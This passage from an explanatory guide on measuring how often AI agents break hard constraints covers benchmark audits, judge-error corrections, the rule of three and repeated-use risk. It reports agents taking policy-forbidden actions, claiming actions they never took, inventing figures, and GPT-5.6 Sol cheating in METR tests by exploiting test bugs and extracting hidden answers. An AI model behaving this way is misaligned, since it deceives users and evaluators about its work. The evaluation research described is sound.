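The study was small, and its participants, recruited through a Twitter post, had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar also teaches the method that the finding supports. The study shows that criteria can drift, but not how often they do in a working team.

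One purpose of error analysis is to add criteria. Loosening them is reasonable for a soft preference but not for a hard constraint. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" would turn "no nuts" into "mostly no nuts", and frequent violations are no reason for the user to accept them.

Some decisions about a hard constraint have to wait until a reader sees a difficult case. For example, the developer may not have considered chocolate labelled "may contain nuts" before a recipe includes it. The reader should decide the case based on what the user needs, write the decision down, and recheck earlier traces against it. The labels on those traces shouldn't be used to test a judge until they have been rechecked.

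The developer can check whether a reader's criteria have changed without the reader noticing by slipping ten early traces into a later batch and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones. This check is worth repeating because Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely.

### Forbidden steps before a correct result

An agent can break a rule and still finish with the right result. As in the mailbox experiment, the final state can look the same whether the user approved an action before or after the agent took it.

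τ-Bench would pass the run either way. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, the benchmark counts a task as solved if the final state matches the one that an official series of actions would produce.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in runs that τ-Bench had passed. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents for an airline and a shop. GPT-5 then read the transcripts with the company's policy and looked for six kinds of fault:

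- The agent took an action that the policy didn't allow.
- It misstated the policy.
- It claimed to have done something it hadn't.
- It misreported data it had looked up.
- It ignored a preference the user had stated.
- It left a direct question unanswered.

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs had at least one of these faults. The agents originally solved 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts. When the researchers counted runs with a fault as failures, that range dropped to 2% to 24%.

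These percentages overstate how often agents took forbidden steps, because they also count failures such as an unanswered question, which is much less serious than a forbidden refund. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have favoured it. The researchers read 131 cases by hand and found some problems in the benchmark, including simulated customers whose odd behaviour let agents succeed by accident. Still, the lowest percentage is high enough to show that a correct final state is poor evidence that the agent followed the rules.

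*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had already found similar problems by using language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to research a question online found the benchmark's answer there. The search also found agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight. A benchmark that records only success gives the same score, zero, to an agent that leaks a user's card details and to one that safely declines the task.

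#### When the trace is wrong

A trace can contain errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked the leaderboard's public records of τ-Bench Airline. The grading software works out the correct final state by carrying out the official actions in the same simulated environment that the agent used. The environment added those actions to the agent's list of actions, and the leaderboard stored the list as the agent's own work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In total, 58 records showed the complete official solution even though the agent had used no tools.

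Someone reading those records could credit an agent with an approval check it never made, or blame it for a booking it never placed. Kirgis and colleagues recorded their runs with the same software, so some of the logs they read may contain these errors. Liu identified the extra actions by comparing each record with the raw log of the agent's calls. The software should label every action with the program that performed it.

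The leaderboard's scores had a related fault. Its general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't start the grader. As a result, only 51% of its runs were graded, and the rest counted as failures. Grading every run closed a 13-point gap between this agent and one designed for the benchmark. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings in October 2026, but left the original records unchanged.

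### Verdicts for each step

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show where the run went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step got +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful, which included breaking a policy. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also got −1, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77.

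Even in successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were wrong across four benchmarks. On τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, the share was 8.0%. Successful runs there averaged 12.6 steps, so each contained about one wrong step on average.

The average of the step verdicts can be misleading. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a fairly high share of correct steps because it stopped early on difficult tasks. Under the labelling rule, one broken constraint can also count as ten wrong steps. A developer should therefore count each violation once and record where it began.

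Fan and colleagues also asked 20 models to label the steps. The models labeled too many steps as correct and often confused neutral steps with wrong ones. A detector with the first tendency would miss violations.

Asking a model to check a trace one step at a time may help. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. When GPT-5.4 read a whole trace at once, 29% of the errors it reported on research tasks and 7% of those it reported on programming tasks were at a step that people had marked. The figures were 82% and 86% when the same model was used in a system that judged steps separately and then assessed the whole run.

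The researchers work for Deepchecks, an evaluation company, and were testing their own system. Their measure also shows only how often a reported location was right. A judge could score 100% by reporting one obvious error and missing all the others, so the result doesn't establish what share of the errors the system finds.

One of their examples shows why it is useful to judge both the separate steps and the whole run. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. Both methods caught the invented figures. Only judging the steps separately revealed a badly formed tool call, and only judging the whole run revealed that the agent had failed to find relevant evidence and kept repeating an approach that didn't work.

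A judge that sees only the step "place order" can't tell that the user wanted to approve the order first, so it also needs the user's constraints and any approvals given so far. It should check whether the agent broke a constraint, not whether it followed one expected sequence of steps. *DynSTEER* (2026) points out that comparing a run with a single reference path penalises legitimate alternatives. For example, an agent may check prices before ingredients, as long as it gets approval before it orders.

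### How to score a run that broke the rules

Once someone finds a forbidden step, they have to decide how to score the run, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, faced this choice in June when it measured the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

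| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The choice of figure also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

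METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which also suits hard constraints. The resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. It could also overstate that ability, because any cheating that METR didn't detect counted as success.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR doesn't report whether the instructions for those tasks explicitly prohibited these actions, or how many runs fell under each part of the definition.

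A run counts as a violation here if it ignored a written ban, but not if it exploited a bug nobody had mentioned. Exploiting the bug broke an expectation rather than a stated constraint, though it may be just as worrying. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore doesn't measure how much the model gained by disobeying explicit instructions. METR also believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

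A developer who wants to count these cases as violations should state the ban in the task, for example "Don't read the test files", and keep the full instructions with the trace. Kirgis and colleagues point out that without the instructions, a reader can't reliably tell whether an agent that took an unexpected route was cheating.

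## Estimating how often a rare violation occurs

A developer who reads traces may learn that an assistant sometimes lets a shop substitute almond biscuits on a nut-free order, but not how often this happens across thousands of orders. To estimate the rate, the developer counts violations in a known number of cases, then accounts for chance, how they chose the cases, and the detector's mistakes.

### What a clean test proves

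Suppose a developer tests 300 requests for nut-free recipes and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If each recipe has a chance p of breaking the constraint, the chance that n independent recipes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no violations in *n* independent cases, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate at about 3/*n*. A test with 300 clean cases therefore rules out only rates above 1%. An assistant that puts nuts in one recipe in 150, after the user asked for none, could still pass. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases.

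The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty requests run ten times each produce 300 recipes, but those recipes provide little information about other requests. The rule also assumes that the detector catches every violation. If it doesn't, the developer should divide the bound by the detector's sensitivity. DriftBench's judge caught only 16.7% of the runs in which people found violations, so 300 passes from a judge with that sensitivity would rule out only rates above 6%.

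When a test does find violations, the developer can calculate an exact interval for the violation rate. In the 2023 allergy study, four of 56 diets were unsafe, a rate of 7.1% with an exact 95% interval of 2.0% to 17.3%. If the true rate were 2.0%, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more unsafe diets, and if it were 17.3%, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.4% to 13.9%. Both ends are too low because the formula treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, which is a poor approximation with so few failures.

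The interval accounts for chance variation but not for the choice of prompts. All four failures involved nuts, so the same model could have a failure rate much higher than 7.1% in an app whose users mostly avoid nuts, and a lower rate in one whose users mostly avoid fish.

### Sampling where violations are likely

Reading traces at random is an inefficient way to study allergy violations if few users mention an allergy. Suppose an app has 10,000 traces, of which 500 state an allergy. The developer draws 200 of those 500 at random and finds six violations. The estimated violation rate among traces that state an allergy is 3%, with an exact confidence interval of 1.1% to 6.4%.

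To find what these violations add to the overall rate, the developer multiplies by the slice's share of all traces:

(500 / 10,000) × (6 / 200) = 0.05 × 3% = 0.15%

Allergy violations therefore contribute 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate, or about 15 traces in 10,000. The overall rate also depends on the other 9,500 traces. If the developer reads 200 of those and finds no violations, the best estimate of the overall rate is still 0.15%. Pooling the two samples would give six in 400, or 1.5%, which is ten times too high.

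The estimate for the larger group is much less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 200 traces is compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.5%, which could add 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. A developer who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore read more of the ordinary traces, while one who wants to protect people with allergies should read more of the 500.

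Some violations are too rare to find even this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is still writing. The method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare failure, and weights the results to compensate. In the paper's experiments on safety tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. To use it for nut-free recipes, a developer would need a way to score how close an unfinished recipe is to including nuts, which may be hard when nuts first appear in the garnish.

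### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The share of outputs that a judge flags is usually not the share that break a constraint, because the judge misses some violations and flags some compliant outputs. If θ is the true violation rate, the flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is the violations that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives:

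θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. The correction works only if the judge flags a larger share of violations than of compliant outputs, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition explicitly.

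In DriftBench, the judge flagged seven of the 109 runs that people had also rated, or 6.4%. With its sensitivity of 16.7% and specificity of 97.5%, the correction gives:

θ = (0.0642 + 0.9747 − 1) / (0.1667 + 0.9747 − 1) = 0.0389 / 0.1413 ≈ 27.5%

The corrected rate is exactly 30 out of 109, the share of runs in which people found violations. The two had to match because the sensitivity and specificity came from the same 109 runs, so the match isn't evidence that the correction works. A real test would apply these error rates to new runs and compare the result with human labels for those runs.

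Suppose the judge then flags 6.4% of 1,000 new runs that nobody has labelled. The corrected rate is again about 27%, but the developer now has to allow for uncertainty in all three inputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance. With violations as the positive class, p for the flagged rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is:

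Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of new outputs, m₀ is the number of labelled compliant outputs and m₁ is the number of labelled violations. The table varies only the sensitivity and applies the formula to 1,000 new runs with a true violation rate of about 27%, a specificity of 97.5%, and error rates measured on 79 compliant runs and 30 violations.

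| Judge's sensitivity | Share of runs flagged | 95% margin of error on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26.5% | ±5 points |
| 80% | 23.7% | ±7 points |
| 50% | 15.5% | ±12 points |
| 16.7% (DriftBench) | 6.4% | ±33 points |

With DriftBench's judge, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. Human labels on the 109 runs had already given a rate of 27.5%, plus or minus about eight points. Adding 1,000 verdicts from this judge and correcting them would make the estimate worse.

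### When a correction is worth using

Correcting for a judge's errors can work well when the judge is more accurate and the outcome is common. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and estimated its error rates from 200 labels. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true score, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

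The frequency of rare violations is much harder to estimate. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. By their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the judge is worth using only when violations occur in more than about 6% of outputs. If both are 99%, the threshold falls to about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat direct labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

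False alarms are the main reason. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 recipes break a constraint, and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 377 recipes, 297 of which are compliant. If the developer measured the judge's error rates on 50 violations and 50 compliant recipes, as *AI Evals* suggests for testing a judge, the corrected rate would be 1%, with a margin of about six percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the specificity. The formula gives a ratio of about 42 labelled compliant recipes to each labelled violation, so a set that works well for testing a judge can be poor for estimating a rare rate.

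A cheaper solution is to have people read every flagged recipe. They would read 377 and confirm 80 violations, which removes the false alarms if the reviewers are accurate. The correction then simplifies to dividing by the sensitivity:

θ = confirmed rate / sensitivity = 0.8% / 0.8 = 1%

The margin falls from six points to about a quarter of a point. The developer still needs a fair estimate of sensitivity, which depends on the violations people find in a random sample of the recipes the judge passed.

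#### Choosing between corrections

Both the Rogan–Gladen correction and its variance formula assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs, and then applied the correction to a set of 65,704 pairs. It calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. A developer could resample whole users in the same way, since one user's recipes are likely to share the same faults.

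An alternative called PPI++ starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much more or less often the judge flags the full set:

θ = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

PPI++ uses a small weight λ when the judge is poor. Suppose DriftBench's judge flagged 8% of a large new batch, compared with 6.4% of the labelled runs. PPI++ would raise the estimate from 27.5% to about 28%. Rogan–Gladen would raise it to about 39%, because it divides the 1.6-point change by 0.14.

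The better answer depends on where the new batch came from. If the labelled runs are a random sample of the same population, the change in flags is probably mostly noise, and PPI++ correctly discounts it. If the developer has since released a new model, the violation rate may really have risen. Lee and colleagues show that PPI-type estimates are then biased, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays valid if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

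A judge's error rates often change from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared correction magnified the error because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

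A developer comparing two versions of a recipe assistant should therefore measure the judge's error rates on each. Fiedler also recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model. A low J, or a clear difference between the two, means the corrected comparison may be wrong. The comparison can also be wrong when there is no clear difference. On maths questions, the data were consistent with no difference in J, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between models that were almost equally accurate.

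### Risk over repeated use

A person with an allergy doesn't use a meal planner once. If each meal has a 2% chance of containing the allergen and the meals are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a week of 21 meals is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²¹ ≈ 35%

The share of users who have a violation during a week depends on whether violations at different meals are independent. Suppose the planner has lost the allergy from its memory for 2% of users and serves them the allergen at every meal, while everyone else is safe. The average risk per meal is 2%, and 2% of users have a violation during the week. At the other extreme, if the risk per meal is the same but no user has more than one violation a week, 42% of users have one. The developer has to follow the same users over several meals to tell these situations apart.

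Keeping the weekly risk of a violation to 1% requires a rate of about 0.05% per meal, or one violation in roughly 2,100 meals. A test would need about 6,300 meals without a violation to establish that rate. Even with a weekly risk of 1%, the risk over a year is about 41% if the weeks are independent.

#### Scoring the worst response

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with scoring criteria written by physicians. It accounts for repeated use with a *worst-at-k* score. The evaluator scores several responses to the same conversation, then calculates the average lowest score in a random group of k responses. Suppose nine of ten responses score 1 and one scores 0. The mean is 0.9, but a random group of five includes the bad response half the time, so the worst-at-5 score is 0.5. The worst-at-10 score is 0 because the group includes all ten responses.

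*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used the same measure on 60 medical cases, with ten responses to each. When scored on the worst of the ten responses (k = 10), the specialised model MedGPT lost about a third of its score, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B each lost two thirds. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

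Because each response's score still combines many criteria, a low worst-at-k score may reflect poor communication rather than a dangerous response. Like the all-pass rate, it also magnifies the effect of a judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of compliant responses, a flawless model would have at least one of ten responses flagged about 26% of the time.

#### Requiring every attempt to succeed

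Tests of agents often report how many tasks an agent completes on all k attempts, a metric usually written *pass^k*. When each attempt is scored pass or fail, *pass^k* is the same as worst-at-k. τ-bench introduced the metric in 2024, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight.

Current models still score much lower when every attempt at a task must succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. Code checked the final database for wrong, missing or extra changes. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also tests agents on business tasks. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running software. The last column of the table shows what each all-attempts score would be if every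 task were equally hard and attempts were independent.

| Test | Model | One attempt | All attempts | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.002% |
| Li and colleagues (20 attempts) | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| *BizAgentBench* (3 attempts) | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23% |
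| Fu and colleagues (5 attempts) | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% | 7% |
| Fu and colleagues (5 attempts) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% | 5% |

Fu and colleagues report the least certain scores, because they used only 20 tasks and calculated the all-attempts figures from each task's pass rate.

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than a point on a single attempt, but by 29 points when a model must succeed on all 20 attempts at a task. Astra tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others, whereas Kimi-K3's failures are spread over more tasks. Astra's failures are therefore easier to find in testing, and a developer could stop it from attempting the tasks it can't do. A single success by Kimi-K3 is weaker evidence that it will succeed next time than a single success by Astra.

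These scores also reflect failures that aren't violations, such as when an agent does nothing. A developer concerned about nuts would need a separate all-k score for the nut constraint. That score would still come from repeating one request, while a week's menus involve 21 different ones, so it can't replace a violation rate measured across varied requests.

### Reporting the results and setting a limit

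*BizAgentBench* reports separately whether an agent reached the goal, followed the required process and respected the rules that protect data and systems, and counts a run as a strict success only if the agent did all three. The models' strict success rates ranged from zero to 64%, but they followed the protection rules in 87% to 100% of runs, so most failures involved missing the goal or not following the process.

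For a recipe assistant, a useful report gives the count and the number of cases for each constraint, how serious the violations were, and how reliable the detector is. It also sets a separate limit for each hard constraint. Here is an invented example:

| Constraint | Violations | Severity | Detector | Estimated rate (95% upper bound) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuts (hard) | 2 of 3,000 | One almond cake, one "may contain nuts" chocolate | Code, with people checking flags; 95% sensitivity | 0.07% (0.22%) | 0.1% |
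| No dairy (hard) | 0 of 4,000 | None | Code, with people checking flags; 95% sensitivity | 0% (0.08%) | 0.1% |
| Under £50 (hard) | 12 of 1,000 | All less than £3 over | Code that adds up prices; no known errors | 1.2% (1.9%) | 2% |
| Not too spicy (soft) | 90 flagged of 600 | Mostly mild | Judge; 80% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 16% after correction | None |

The report should also give the share of outputs that pass every check, for example 5,100 of 6,000, or 85%. That figure shouldn't decide the release, because most of the 900 failures could be spicy curries.

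The nut constraint blocks the release because, although its estimated violation rate is below the limit, the data are compatible with a rate more than twice the limit. With two violations, the test would have needed about 6,600 cases to pass. Comparing the upper bound with the limit requires the developer to show that the rate is low enough, which is reasonable when users are the ones harmed by a mistake. A limit of 0.1% per meal still means a weekly risk of about 2%, so the developer should account for repeated use when choosing the limit.

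Dividing the upper bound by an estimated sensitivity, as the table does, ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test that accounts for it. The developer assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and approves the system only if the judge flags so few outputs that the count would be unlikely under that assumption. The method lowers the number of flagged outputs allowed for approval to account for uncertainty about both of the judge's error rates.

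The test can be very hard to pass. Suppose the limit is 1%, the assistant writes 10,000 new recipes, and the judge's 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity were measured on 50 violations and 950 compliant recipes. The formula of Feng and colleagues then approves the assistant only if the judge flags fewer than about 2.8% of the new recipes. Because the judge flags 3% of compliant recipes, an assistant with no violations would fail more often than not. If people check every flag, the assistant passes with up to 62 confirmed violations, and an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5% would have only about 40.

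The developer should set the limit and the number of cases before seeing any results, and use new cases for each retest. Otherwise a bad version can pass by luck. A version whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.
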